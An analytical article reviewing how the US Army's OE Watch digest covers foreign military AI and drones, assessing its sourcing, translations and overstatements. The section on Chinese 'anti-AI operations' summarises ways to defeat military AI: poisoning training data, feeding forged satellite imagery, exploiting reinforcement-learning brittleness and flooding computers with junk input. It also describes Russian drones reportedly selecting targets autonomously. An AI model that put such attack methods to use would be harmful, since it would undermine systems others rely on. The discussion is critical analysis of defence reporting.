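# OE Watch, the US Army's Digest of Foreign Military Press, and Its Coverage of Military AI

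## What OE Watch is and how an item is made

OE Watch, short for Operational Environment Watch, is an unclassified US Army periodical. Its analysts select passages from the foreign press, translate them where necessary, and print them with a short commentary. The Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), a research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has published it since 2011. "Operational environment" is the Army's term for the conditions in which it may have to operate, including foreign forces and their technology, so a single issue may cover subjects as different as Russian pipeline troops and Mexican tariffs.

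The Army founded the Foreign Military Studies Office in 1986, 25 years before OE Watch began, as the Soviet Army Studies Office. William Richardson, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, initiated the project, which was modelled on a British research centre at Sandhurst. The office says its task was to learn about the Soviet Army, mainly from that army's own writings, and to explain the findings, unclassified, to everyone from military students to senior leaders. Its staff included academics and Foreign Area Officers, Army officers who specialise in a particular region. After the Soviet Union fell, the office took its present name and a worldwide remit.

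FMSO kept using the method after the Soviet Army ceased to exist, and it still defines its interest as what "they think they think", meaning how foreign soldiers, officials and journalists describe their own situation. This is narrower than the truth about foreign forces. A Chinese newspaper's account of a new weapon is good evidence of what Chinese editors wanted readers to believe, but weaker evidence of what the weapon can do.

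FMSO has slightly changed its description of OE Watch over the years. The library record for the Foreign Military Studies Office's *Operational environment watch* (2011) quotes an early version with the phrase "translated selections and analysis". By 2018 "analysis" had become "commentary", and the 2024 and 2025 issues use "background". It is unclear whether the change was meant to be significant, but the later words better describe what is printed.

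### From monthly volumes to irregular issues

OE Watch began as a monthly in numbered volumes. One issue from 2018, when there was also a mobile edition, lists 55 items over nearly 70 pages, grouped by region. By 2023 the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO) seems to have been publishing articles as separate files, because the notes in issue 3 of its *OE Watch* (2024) cite articles from the previous year at their own web addresses.

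That 2024 issue is in the current format, a numbered magazine of 15 to 20 items. China, Russia and Iran now each have their own section, and North Korea also has one in 2025. Most other countries share a section headed "Global Operational Environment", and another section covers terrorism and transnational crime.

The numbered issues stopped appearing monthly. In 2025, the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO)'s *OE Watch* (2025) reached issue 3 on 6 May, according to the date in the file's name. Issue 6 is dated 31 July, and issue 7 is dated 16 September. Issue 8 followed three months later, on 17 December, and issue 9 only two weeks after that, on 31 December. The second issue of 2026 was out by early April. It is uncertain how regularly FMSO has published since then.

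The Army reorganised the commands above FMSO during the long gap of autumn 2025. In September the masthead still listed the office under Training and Doctrine Command; by December its parent was the new Transformation and Training Command, or T2COM. Another Army unit took on the new command's name on 2 October 2025, according to *75th USARIC Evaluates Emerging Army Technologies at Cyber Quest 25* (2025) on the trade site Soldier Systems. OE Watch changed little visibly, as FMSO kept the same editors and changed only the command's name in its statement of purpose.

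OE Watch items can appear months after the reports they draw on. The robot item in issue 8 rests on Chinese reports from mid-July, five months before the date on the file. For the lead items of the other 2025 issues named here, the delay is between three and four months. This matters little for an article about military doctrine, but more for a claim that a piece of equipment is the first of its kind.

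### Making an item

FMSO set out the procedure in guidelines for contributors in 2013. A contributor chooses a non-American source and translates a short excerpt that fairly represents the whole. The contributor then picks one key quotation from the excerpt and writes roughly three paragraphs of commentary to introduce it. Contributors may not give policy advice or write in the first person. If the source is ambiguous, they must leave it ambiguous and not supply an "answer". No later guidelines have come to light. FMSO currently describes its intended readers as the Army's leadership, analysts, and schools.

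An item from issue 9 by Cindy Hurst, an FMSO analyst, has all the usual parts. It describes how a brigade of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, changed its training. The brigade used to divide its soldiers into a "Red Army" and a "Blue Army" with fixed roles, and the Blue side's ambushes had become predictable. The two sides now swap roles.

The label "OE Watch Commentary" appears under the title and Hurst's name, followed by three paragraphs, as the old guidelines prescribe. The first two retell the Chinese article. In the third, Hurst assesses the change as a significant step towards realistic training and says the PLA might cope better with surprise if other units adopted it. The layout doesn't separate retelling from assessment, so the reader has to watch for phrases such as "according to the article" and notice when they stop.

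OE Watch prints the key quotation in large type beside the commentary. In this item, it is a pair of questions the soldiers are supposed to ask themselves, one of which is "If the enemy doesn't fall for our trick, what should we do?" The item also has a photograph of Chinese soldiers, but it was taken during an exercise in Mongolia in 2015 and has no connection with the brigade. Unrelated pictures are common in OE Watch; the item on Chinese combat robots in issue 8 has one of a robotic guide dog on an Israeli university campus. The captions identify the pictures accurately, but a reader who skims could think they show what the item describes.

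The source line comes next and gives the author, the original Chinese headline, an English translation, the date and the web address. The analyst also adds a brief description of the outlet in brackets after its name. For readers who don't know Sina or Sohu, two large Chinese websites, this description is almost the only guide to how far to trust the article, but it can vary between issues. Issue 3 of 2024 describes Sohu as a Beijing internet company that provides information on Chinese affairs, while issue 8 of 2025 calls it a "popular pro-government Chinese-language website" aimed at young people and gamers.

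The excerpts follow, about half a page in this case. They are much shorter than the article, and the commentary draws on parts that are not translated. For example, Hurst mentions a squad leader, long a mainstay of the Red side, who learned to build defensive positions after switching to Blue. That soldier does not appear in the excerpts, so anyone who wants to check the story must go to the Chinese original.

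An item ends with notes, which can be its most useful part or can introduce errors. In one note here, Hurst writes that Red typically stands for the adversary and Blue for the Chinese side. Chinese exercises normally use the colours the other way round, as they seem to in the excerpt, where the soldiers sharpen their skills on the "grinding stone" of the Blue Army. In a more helpful note, to an item on 6G networks in issue 6, Hurst warns that the English-language source is unclear, was probably machine-translated from Chinese, and uses three different terms for what is likely one technology.

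The 2025 issues mostly still follow the 2013 rules. The sources are foreign but not always translated, since FMSO also takes excerpts from the *Financial Times*, *Nikkei Asia* and the English edition of China's *Global Times*. The commentaries avoid the first person, and some handle ambiguity well. In issue 3, Hurst reports that US officials believe a huge building site near Beijing will be a wartime command centre, then gives the view of a researcher in Taipei who thought it could only be an administrative site or a large training base. But the commentary ends by advising that the project "should be carefully monitored", which comes close to the sort of recommendation the guidelines ruled out.

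Each issue also prints a disclaimer that the views are those of the individual author and do not represent the policy of the Army, the Department of Defense or the US government.

### How much of it concerns AI

Very little of OE Watch is about AI or unmanned systems. Going by their contents pages, issues 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 of 2025 hold 108 items, of which nine, or one in twelve, are mainly on those subjects. Issues 2, 7 and 8 account for 56 of the items and four of the nine. Issue 2 alone has 17 items, including one of the nine. The table gives the remaining counts.

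| Issue (2025) | Items | Mainly on AI or unmanned systems | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 1 | A Chinese design for a missile that chooses its own manoeuvres |
| 6 | 18 | 3 | China's drone industry; unmanned regiments for the Russian Navy; Iranian work on drone swarms |
| 7 | 19 | 2 | Chinese ideas for attacking an enemy's AI; drones in the hands of Latin American criminal groups |
| 8 | 20 | 1 | Chinese "robot wolves" in an infantry exercise |
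| 9 | 15 | 1 | A Russian view of the human part in drone warfare |

The count of nine leaves out two close calls: the 6G test in issue 6, which used drones as targets, and Uzbekistan's purchase of a Turkish drone in issue 3. Including both would make it eleven. Other items mention AI in passing, such as Hurst's account of a Beijing parade, which notes that the PLA wants to integrate AI into its combat network. Counting these items as well would not change the proportion much.

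The small number of items on AI and unmanned systems in 2025 was not unusual. None of the 17 items in issue 3 of 2024 is mainly about either subject. The 2018 issue with 55 items has three whose titles plainly concern unmanned systems (two Russian, one Iranian) and one on China's pursuit of emerging technologies in general.

The editors seem to think items about AI or unmanned systems will attract readers. The five issues in the table each advertise three items on the cover, and four of those 15 are about AI or unmanned systems, roughly three times their share of the contents.

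Issue 9 lists only ten analysts and contributors for the whole world, and Hurst wrote all four Chinese items in the table. The coverage of Chinese military AI in these issues therefore largely reflects one analyst's choice of articles. This gives it some consistency, but also means that any interest or blind spot of Hurst's would affect all of it.

### Unmanned does not mean autonomous

Only four of the eight items in the table are about AI itself: the missile, the Iranian swarms, the attacks on enemy AI, and the Russian argument about how far AI can replace people. The other four are mainly about uncrewed vehicles.

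An unmanned system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, controlled by a person, software or both. A soldier may steer it by radio from a few hundred metres away, watching through its camera, or mark points on a map and let the software fly it from one to the next. The second method gives the system a modest degree of autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without moment-to-moment human control. Autonomy can vary by task, so a machine that navigates largely on its own may still need a soldier to control its firing.

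Press reports tend to blur the difference between autonomous and human-operated machines, because a drone that seems intelligent makes a better story. One of the Chinese articles behind the "robot wolves" item in issue 8 credits drones with excellent vision and quick reactions, as if they fought by themselves. But the same passage adds that infantrymen "need to be proficient in the operation of drones", so the drones have human pilots. The excerpts list what the robots can carry and climb over, but leave open whether a soldier steers them or decides when they shoot.

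Conversely, military AI doesn't have to control a vehicle. One example is software that searches satellite pictures for targets and lists them for an officer.

The missile in issue 3 is a much clearer case of autonomy. A long-range ballistic missile is easiest to intercept in the middle of its flight, when its booster has burned out and it coasts through space on a path the defender can calculate. It may dodge the interceptor by swerving, but each swerve uses some of its limited fuel and carries it away from its target. A team of Chinese researchers proposed letting an onboard program decide first when to manoeuvre and then for how long, provided the missile can still correct its course and hit its target. The program learns by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which good results earn a reward.

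In the team's simulations, the interceptor missed by at least 21.3 metres, and each decision took about four thousandths of a second on a small, simple chip. No person could steer that fast, and the design does not require one. Hurst, who included the research paper's summary among the excerpts, notes that it is unclear how far the work has progressed or whether the technology will ever be ready.

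## What OE Watch has reported about Chinese military AI

OE Watch ran an item in about December 2019 on "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its weapons, command and planning. The word is a fairly literal translation of the Chinese *zhinenghua*. An Army blog reprinted the item as "Intelligentization and a Chinese Vision of Future War", and The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, links to the reprint where it uses the word.

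*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says Chinese military writers describe modernisation as three successive phases that often overlap. The first is mechanization. The second, "informatization", means using information technology to direct forces, guide precision weapons and operate in space and cyberspace. The third, intelligentization, adds AI and other advanced technologies. President Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in a speech to the 2017 Party Congress, which also set 2020 as the date for basic mechanization. The definition of intelligentization could cover almost any new software, so a claim that a Chinese unit is becoming "intelligent" means little without an explanation of what the software does.

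OE Watch may not have covered Chinese military AI right away. The Foreign Military Studies Office's issue for December 2017, about two months after Xi's speech, has eight items on the Asia-Pacific and none on that subject, though a single issue is weak evidence.

By 2022, intelligentization was appearing in items on other subjects. In issue 3 of that year's OE Watch, from the Foreign Military Studies Office, the analyst Peter Wood wrote about Xi's instructions to a PLA conference on weapons. Wood reports a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, of faster mechanization and the integration of "informationized" and "intelligent (smart)" systems. He adds that China may miss its deadlines and that the PLA appears to have revised its 2020 goal for mechanization. The translated Chinese text acknowledges "significant gaps" between China and the strongest military powers, and its only statement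 on AI is that signs of "intelligence" are emerging in modern warfare. *China’s UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application* (Wood and Kite, 2025), in another Army publication, gives 2035 as the PLA's date for achieving "intelligentized" warfare, so 2027 looks like an intermediate step.

OE Watch has translated *zhinenghua* as both "intelligent" and "intelligentized", so searching the archive for "intelligentization" would miss most of the items below. In several excerpts from the army newspaper *PLA Daily*, "military intelligence" almost certainly means military AI rather than spying.

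### Attacking an enemy's AI

"China Develops Capabilities for Anti-AI Operations", by Hurst, is the longest treatment of AI itself, and the Foreign Military Studies Office advertised it on the cover of issue 7 of 2025. Hurst drew on two Chinese articles. *PLA Daily* published one on 20 May 2025 under a headline about "intelligent warfare". The other appeared a few days later on Tencent, a commercial internet platform, under a headline about the PLA disclosing three ways to counter AI.

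The *PLA Daily* writer starts by saying that a military AI system needs data, algorithms to turn the data into decisions, and enough computing power to do it quickly. An attacker can target any of the three.

Small changes in data can make a model fail. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, or feed false data to a model already in use. The Tencent writer imagines an enemy AI studying satellite pictures before an air strike and receiving thousands of forged photographs of airfields, along with air-defence positions that do not exist. The writer says this would be ridiculously cheap, needing only a few hackers and some open-source algorithms. Making the pictures may well be cheap, but neither excerpt explains how the hackers would get them into an enemy's satellite feed, which is surely the hard part.

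Algorithms are vulnerable because they adapt poorly to situations unlike those they learned from. Hurst's notes include the example of the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol, who found a weakness in Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. (Lee won one of their five games in 2016.) The military example in *PLA Daily* is a swarm of reconnaissance drones that plans its routes by reinforcement learning. If the other side behaves strangely, the rewards the program learned from no longer guide it well, and the swarm searches less efficiently.

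Hurst's commentary muddles this example. It places the strange behaviour in the "reinforcement learning phase" of programming the swarm, as if the attacker had to interfere during training, whereas the *PLA Daily* writer seems to have a reconnaissance mission in mind. It also puts the example in a paragraph about the Tencent article, in which the swarm is instead the deceiver, flying patterns like a Chinese square dance to confuse the enemy's AI.

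The *PLA Daily* writer distinguishes "hard" from "soft" attacks on computing power. A hard attack destroys or cuts off the enemy's computing centres and networks. The Tencent writer considers these centres more delicate than aircraft carriers because they need steady electricity, a constant temperature and fibre-optic cables, and suggests combining electromagnetic pulse bombs with cyberattacks. A soft attack floods the enemy's computers with meaningless images, sound and signals to waste their capacity. Hurst's commentary covers the fragility of computing centres but omits the soft attack, although the excerpt describes it.

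Most of this is plausible but not very new. Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that small changes to an input can cause a model to make errors, and armies were using decoys and cutting power lines long before that. It is harder to tell whether the PLA is building anything.

### From a call for research to a capability

The *PLA Daily* writer argues that research on the concepts, principles and methods of anti-AI warfare is necessary to understand intelligent warfare and to "seize the future". The writer presumably thinks there is not enough research yet. The Tencent writer goes further, stating that the PLA "is researching" how to confuse an enemy's AI. The contents page of issue 7 also uses "is researching", but Hurst's commentary opens with the PLA "focusing heavily" on such operations, and in the title China "develops capabilities".

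Neither excerpt names a laboratory, a unit, a budget, a device or a trial. The Tencent article also reads like a livelier retelling of the one in *PLA Daily*. The two came out within days of each other, have the same three targets, and use drone swarms to illustrate the same point about algorithms. If it is a retelling, the claim that research is under way may only be a Tencent writer's interpretation of a call for research.

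The PLA may still have such capabilities. Any large army with jammers, decoys and missiles already has some of the means, and some Chinese laboratory is probably working on ways to fool AI. But supporting the title would take evidence such as a contract, a report of a trial, or an exercise in which one side attacked the other's software. Hurst's excerpts support only the smaller claim that in May 2025 the PLA's own newspaper presented attacks on AI to its readers as a part of future war. An American officer could still use that, for instance as a reason to ask how a targeting system would cope with forged images.

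OE Watch printed the Tencent writer's conclusion in large type: "The smarter the system, the more vulnerable it is." Hurst ends the commentary with much the same point, which also applies to China. The missile design in issue 3, which Hurst had covered four months earlier, depends on reinforcement learning, the method that the *PLA Daily* writer expects strange behaviour to defeat. An interceptor that flew unlike those in the Chinese simulations might have that effect, though Hurst does not connect the two items.

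### The robot wolves

The PLA's four-legged "robot wolves" certainly exist. In July 2025 the military channel of China Central Television showed infantry of the PLA's 76th Group Army attacking a position with the robots and flying drones. Hurst wrote about the footage in the Foreign Military Studies Office's issue 8 of 2025, using articles from *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, and from the commercial sites Sohu and NetEase.

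The robot weighs about 70 kilograms and comes in versions for attack, reconnaissance, transport and support. Hurst reports that some of the robots in the footage carry assault rifles and others carry reconnaissance equipment. *Global Times* adds that the robot can climb ladders and get over high obstacles, but its source for this is the manufacturer, the state-owned China South Industries Group. The company showed the robot to the public at the Zhuhai air show in 2024.

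The soldiers attacked in the PLA's traditional "three-three" pattern, in which three advance while another three give covering fire, and others take over when the attackers run out of ammunition. Drones and robots now do some of the scouting and shooting. The NetEase writer says they have "profoundly reshaped" the pattern, a phrase Hurst repeats. The Sohu excerpt is more measured on this point and describes the troops as still adhering to the pattern.

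The Chinese sources disagree about the size of the exercise. *Global Times* reported that it involved two motorized infantry companies, and Hurst repeats this. The Sohu article describes two small teams from a single company-level unit, one working with the robot and one with drones. A company usually has a hundred soldiers or more, so *Global Times* describes a trial by a substantial force, while Sohu describes a demonstration by a few squads. Hurst does not mention the discrepancy.

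The Sohu and NetEase articles have the same headline and appeared a day apart, so they are probably one article on two sites. The Chinese headline claims that the robot has become widespread (*puji*) in the 76th Group Army. OE Watch translates this as "popular", which understates the claim. The excerpts show only that the robot took part in one drill, and Hurst sensibly doesn't repeat the claim.

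The footage of the robot walking beside soldiers does not show how autonomous it is, because somebody could be steering it. The reconnaissance version sends its data back, presumably to a person. The NetEase writer reports that the wolves have begun to "take over" dangerous jobs from soldiers on foot, but an operator could still be making every decision.

Hurst's commentary makes the robot seem more capable than the excerpts do. Hurst credits "the robots and UAVs" with accuracy, vision and quick reactions, although the Sohu writer was praising only the drones. A reader of the commentary alone could easily think that the robot wolf spots and shoots targets unaided. The excerpts do not cover what the robot does when it loses its radio link, which would be useful to know.

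### Missiles, drone sales and 6G

Hurst handles the evidence better in the missile item, published in issue 3 of 2025 from the Foreign Military Studies Office. It too includes a boastful article from Tencent, which predicts that the American system for intercepting missiles in mid-flight will become "a decoration". But Hurst also gives the summary of the research paper on which the article is based, which reports only simulations. American interceptors destroy a warhead by colliding with it, so the warhead would survive if real interceptors missed by 21.3 metres, as the simulated ones did.

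Hurst also examined the researchers' affiliations. The Tencent writer says the team's leader, Xian Yong, is at the Rocket Force University of Engineering, but the paper lists a "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology". A note to the item cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's view that this institute may not exist and may be a cover name for the university. The affiliation ties the work to the branch of the PLA that operates China's missiles, but it does not show that the branch has adopted the design. The item's title, "China's Plan To Render Antiballistic Missile Systems Less Effective", therefore misrepresents a proposal by some researchers as a state plan.

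In issue 6 of 2025, the Foreign Military Studies Office covered a Chinese drone forecast that is mainly about business. The report, which Hurst thinks an industry alliance probably released, predicts that China's drone industry will reach one trillion yuan (about 139 billion dollars) by 2030. Only one sentence mentions AI, and in it the alliance's chairman expects drones and AI to become more closely integrated. The excerpts don't mention the armed forces. Hurst adds the military implications in the commentary, writing that a bigger industry gives China a wider base for innovation and more influence over its customers abroad.

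OE Watch may also have misread the forecast. Its contents page says China will become "the first nation" with a trillion-yuan drone industry, but the excerpt states only that China's drone industry "will be the first" to reach a trillion yuan. The alliance promotes the "low-altitude economy", which also includes air taxis and other small aircraft, and the other excerpt, from *Global Times*, describes drones as "taking the lead" within that economy. So the forecast probably means that drones will reach a trillion yuan before China's other low-altitude businesses do, which would be a much smaller achievement than reaching it before every other country.

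The 6G item in the same issue describes how Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing sent radio signals from a base station to three types of drone and worked out their positions from the reflections, much as radar does. The item's only link to military AI is Hurst's suggestion, repeated on the contents page, that such precise positioning will be critical for AI-driven drone swarms. The excerpt from the Chinese article doesn't mention AI-driven swarms or give any result of the test. Hurst also dates the conference where the laboratory announced its network to May 2025, although the article reporting it is from 14 April.

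### The 2022 items on minds and training

Kevin McCauley covered "cognitive domain operations" in issue 10 of the Foreign Military Studies Office's OE Watch in 2022. These are attempts to influence an enemy's perceptions, feelings and judgment to control or confuse its decisions. McCauley's source was a *PLA Daily* article by an author at the Space Engineering University of the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare. AI appears only once in the excerpts, in a list of core technologies to develop that also includes neural networks and "psychological attack and defense". The author wants to use these technologies to sort large amounts of information and predict what will happen.

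McCauley chose the article because, unlike others in *PLA Daily*, it called for physical force. McCauley writes that the author favours striking first, at the enemy's decision-making centre, communications hubs and early-warning systems, and the title includes the phrase "Preemption and Hard Kill". The excerpts contain no such passage and end with the hope of defeating the enemy without fighting. McCauley may well have summarised the full article correctly, but an English reader cannot check the item's most alarming claim.

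In the 2025 anti-AI article, the author also combines deception with physical attack and wants to spoil the information the other side relies on. By then the target had widened from human commanders to include their software.

Another item by McCauley in the same issue concerns the PLA's weaknesses. *PLA Daily* had complained that military colleges were still poorly connected with the army's training, and called for research on AI and unmanned operations to be brought into the classroom. McCauley's commentary says the article claims that the PLA lacks technological literacy in both fields. The translated excerpt is milder, saying that new technology demands "higher and higher" literacy from officers and soldiers. Still, an admission of this kind is better evidence than a boast about a robot, because an official newspaper has little reason to invent faults in its own army's schools.

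FMSO's Issue 3 of 2022 has two more items that touch on AI. One has the suitably cautious title "Chinese AI Researchers Claim Success in Teaching Drones To Win Dogfights". In the other, Hurst reports that a brigade of the 82nd Group Army had brought big data, drones and AI into its training. The excerpt mentions eight rebuilt training fields and 16 broken brigade records, but not what the AI did.

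### Analysts and recurring subjects

Three analysts wrote most of these items. Wood follows official plans and slogans, including one about "new-type combat capabilities." Wood explained it in a February 2023 item and encountered it again in the *PLA Daily* editorial for Army Day 2025, translated in issue 8. McCauley wrote on doctrine and education in 2022 but is not among the contributors listed in the 2025 issues. Hurst was covering the Asia-Pacific by 2017 and tends to write about equipment and exercises. Hurst's "China Introduces New Unmanned Systems in Combat Exercises" appeared in November 2024, before the item on robot wolves.

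The sources changed along with the analysts. In 2022 Wood and McCauley took their excerpts on these subjects from the PLA's own newspaper and news site. Of the five Hurst items from 2025 described above, only the one on anti-AI operations used *PLA Daily*. The others relied on state media, commercial platforms and the one journal paper. *PLA Daily* is propaganda too, but it is written for soldiers and sometimes describes problems that the army wants to fix. Writers on Tencent or Sohu need clicks, and a story claiming that an American missile shield has been made useless will attract more readers than one about a shortage of qualified instructors.

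## What OE Watch has reported about Russia and other states

Hurst's Chinese items are mostly about technology, but OE Watch's recent items on Russian drones tend to be about who will operate them and under whose command. In issue 2 of 2025, for example, the FMSO analyst Chuck Bartles wrote about Russia's plan to create "Unmanned Vehicle Troops". He drew on a 17 December 2024 article in *Izvestia*, a pro-government Russian newspaper, which reported that the troops would become a new branch of arms by the third quarter of 2025.

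*Izvestia* also reported that Russian forces were using more than 3,500 drones a day, or nearly 1.3 million a year. The figure does not show how many of these drones had any AI aboard, but most probably had none.

Most other writers in English translate the Russian name, *voyska bespilotnykh sistem*, as "Unmanned Systems Forces", so a search for Bartles's version will miss nearly everything published about the branch since.

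### Why a new branch suggests permanence

Russia has three military services: the Ground Forces, the Aerospace Forces and the Navy. Each service contains several branches of arms, such as tank, engineering or submarine forces, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*. The Airborne Forces and the Strategic Rocket Forces are branches that belong to no service.

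Bartles infers from the plan that Russia regards unmanned vehicles as a permanent part of its forces. This is reasonable, because an army would be unlikely to set up a whole branch for weapons it expected to give up after the war. A branch takes much more work to set up than a wartime detachment, which a commander can form in a few weeks and later disband. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the defence ministry was registering new military specialities, absorbing informal drone detachments, and bringing volunteers' projects to buy and develop drones into its own bureaucracy.

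The inference was a modest one, however. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, had announced the plan at a ministry meeting in December 2024, and Long War Journal's *Russia announces plans to form Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024) covered the speech in English the same month. That article gives the same target date and already describes the plan as a wish to institutionalise Russia's wartime changes. It also cautions that President Putin still had to approve the plan and that Belousov had not explained where the new branch would fit.

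### What became of the plan

The plan went ahead roughly on time. Russia was forming drone regiments before OE Watch published the item. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia creates separate regiments of unmanned systems to strengthen its army* (2025), from late January, describes a regiment of 1,342 people in the Central Military District. *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization* (Parfonov, 2026) dates the branch's headquarters to 1 March 2025.

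Putin confirmed in June that Russia was forming the branch. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, dates his order establishing it to the autumn. *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, published by Ukrainska Pravda on 12 November 2025, reports Russia's announcement that the branch existed and was expanding its units. So Russia either met the third-quarter target or missed it by weeks.

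The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects the reform to produce about 190 battalions. Most will fly drones and operate within the Ground Forces, the Airborne Forces and the Naval Infantry, which suggests the branch will mainly train, equip and supervise units that fight under other commanders. Plans for ground robot units are less advanced because the technology is at an early stage. Parfonov describes a central command responsible for development, procurement, training and deployment.

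These later reports support Bartles's inference. Russia is setting up a higher military academy for the branch. In January 2026 it began a recruitment drive that, according to Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026), puts unusual emphasis on the quality of candidates.

It is less certain that the branch makes Russian drones more effective. The Institute for the Study of War warned that centralising the drone units might make them less effective. In 2026 Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine was "surging ahead" in some aspects of tactical drone use. This is consistent with the warning, but Ukraine's own improvements could also explain it. Defence24's *Russia bets on drone forces. Will Ukraine lose its edge?* says there is still very little reliable information about the branch.

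### More about organisation than AI

Other OE Watch items on Russian drones have a similar emphasis. A 2024 item covers how Russia evaluates drone combat missions, and one in issue 6 of 2025 covers unmanned regiments for the Russian Navy. Of the Russian items in the 2025 issues counted earlier, only the issue 9 item, on how far AI can replace people, is about AI itself.

This emphasis is defensible, since much of the effect of drones depends on how an army distributes them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) compares two schemes, both called "Drone Line". Ukraine set up five drone regiments and brigades to reinforce the units holding the front and to extend the zone in which drones hunt Russian troops from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the Russian forward line. The Russian scheme organised the attack-drone units already within one army, which held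 32 kilometres of front. An officer facing either scheme would need to know about it, even if every drone had a human pilot.

But OE Watch readers may have learned little about how Russian AI was developing. It performed poorly at first. The Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, can lock on to a target and steer itself, but the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that this feature had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last minute. Both Russia and Ukraine had trouble getting such drones to work at the front, and turned to producing more drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed.

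### The drone without a radio

By June 2025 Russia seemed to have something more advanced. Ukraine's military intelligence reported that Russian forces near Sumy were using an attack drone called the V2U, which could search for and select targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) repeated the report in English two days later.

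Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that the V2U drone is probably fully autonomous. The study, published in April by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, bases this on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones. The examiners found a computer powerful enough to run AI software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the V2U. In combat, the drones flew where navigation signals were blocked, chose targets independently, and apparently used visual markings to coordinate. Russia has kept using and modifying them despite civilian casualties.

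The drone's lack of communication parts is strong evidence that nobody steers it in flight. It is weaker evidence of how the drone chooses a target, because someone could have narrowed the choice before launch, for example by limiting its search area. The examiners also belong to one side in the war. Bondar writes in the summary that Russia has "likely" fielded such a system, but drops the qualification in the introduction.

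None of the items in issues 6 to 9 of 2025 is mainly about the V2U, although all four issues came out after the Ukrainian report. The Foreign Military Studies Office's interest in how foreign armies describe themselves may partly explain this. A Russian newspaper is a good source on a planned regiment, but it has little reason to publicise a drone that picks its own targets and has killed civilians. Still, the Ukrainian report was open source, and OE Watch does use Ukrainian publications. Issue 7 includes an excerpt from the Ukrainian site focus.ua about foreigners fighting for Russia.

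### Volunteers, imported parts and unfulfilled promises

In the CSIS study, Bondar also finds that many successful Russian drones began with civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, and that the state paid for mass production only after a design had proved itself in combat. Private drone schools adopted new models faster than state schools and passed operators' complaints back to the engineers. Belousov's ministry is now absorbing some of these volunteer projects, so the reform Bartles reported could slow down the people who improved Russia's drones if the ministry leaves them too little freedom.

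Most of the hardware that makes AI possible on these drones comes from abroad. Of 705 such components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, Bondar attributes 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory to American companies, and less than 9 percent of all the components to China. The Institute for the Study of War, however, reported that Russian developers were increasingly relying on Chinese components for AI. Both could be right if China's share is small but rising. For software, Russian developers adapt freely available foreign models, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than trying to compete with the leading laboratories.

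Bondar's account of Kronshtadt, a private Russian maker of large drones, shows how relying on the press can mislead an analyst. In 2021 the company presented Grom, a planned combat drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. The small drones would exchange data, divide tasks and replace one another in flight. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop swarm software, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own attempts had failed. A year later Kronshtadt showed only a new version of Grom's airframe.

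Bondar found no public evidence that the swarm had entered service, and Ukrainian soldiers interviewed for the study could not confirm its use. Russia has often sent half-finished weapons to the front, so its failure to send this one suggests the swarm never got past the concept stage. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

The Russian state news agency TASS had carried several of the company's claims. If OE Watch had translated one of those reports, the item could have met all of FMSO's guidelines and still left readers believing in a swarm that did not exist. Bondar reduced this risk by comparing official documents and press reports with more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews, whereas an OE Watch item is usually based on one or two articles.

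### Iran and other states

OE Watch published little in 2025 about AI or unmanned systems in countries other than China and Russia. In the six issues counted earlier, the only item on AI itself from any of these countries is issue 6's item on Iranian work on drone swarms. Kronshtadt's record is a reason to read that item cautiously, because announcing a swarm is far easier than making one work under jamming.

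Those issues have no item mainly about AI or unmanned systems in Turkey, Israel, India or North Korea, though most of these countries appear in items on other subjects. In issue 7, for example, the Foreign Military Studies Office covered Indian artillery, Turkish soldiers in Somalia and a North Korean destroyer damaged at its launch. The Iranian item in that issue is about ballistic missiles fired at Israel.

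### Drones in the hands of criminal groups

Ryan Berg's item on Latin American criminal groups, also in issue 7, is about drones and does not mention AI. Berg used two articles from the Argentine news site Infobae. The first describes the "Drone Operators", a unit of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel in Mexico. The unit attacks rival groups and local communities with explosives, and publicises the attacks on social media to show what it can do. Residents of Michoacán said that in April 2024 some of its bombs gave off gases that affected people's breathing.

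The second article reports testimony to Colombia's congress by General Luis Emilio Cardozo, the commander of the army. Drones dropping explosives had killed two of his soldiers. Cardozo said that when the army jams a drone's frequency, the criminals switch to another. This suggests that the drones still depend on a radio link, and therefore probably on a human pilot. A drone like the V2U has no link to an operator, so jamming would not force a change of frequency.

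Some claims in Berg's commentary don't appear in the translated excerpts. Berg writes that the cartel increasingly uses drones against the Mexican state, but the only targets named in the excerpt are rival groups and communities. Berg also writes that the Colombian army will set up an anti-drone unit with its own equipment budget. According to the excerpt, the defence ministry has contracted mobile teams to protect important units, and the army is only starting to consider building its own anti-drone systems. The missing details may be in the untranslated parts of the articles.

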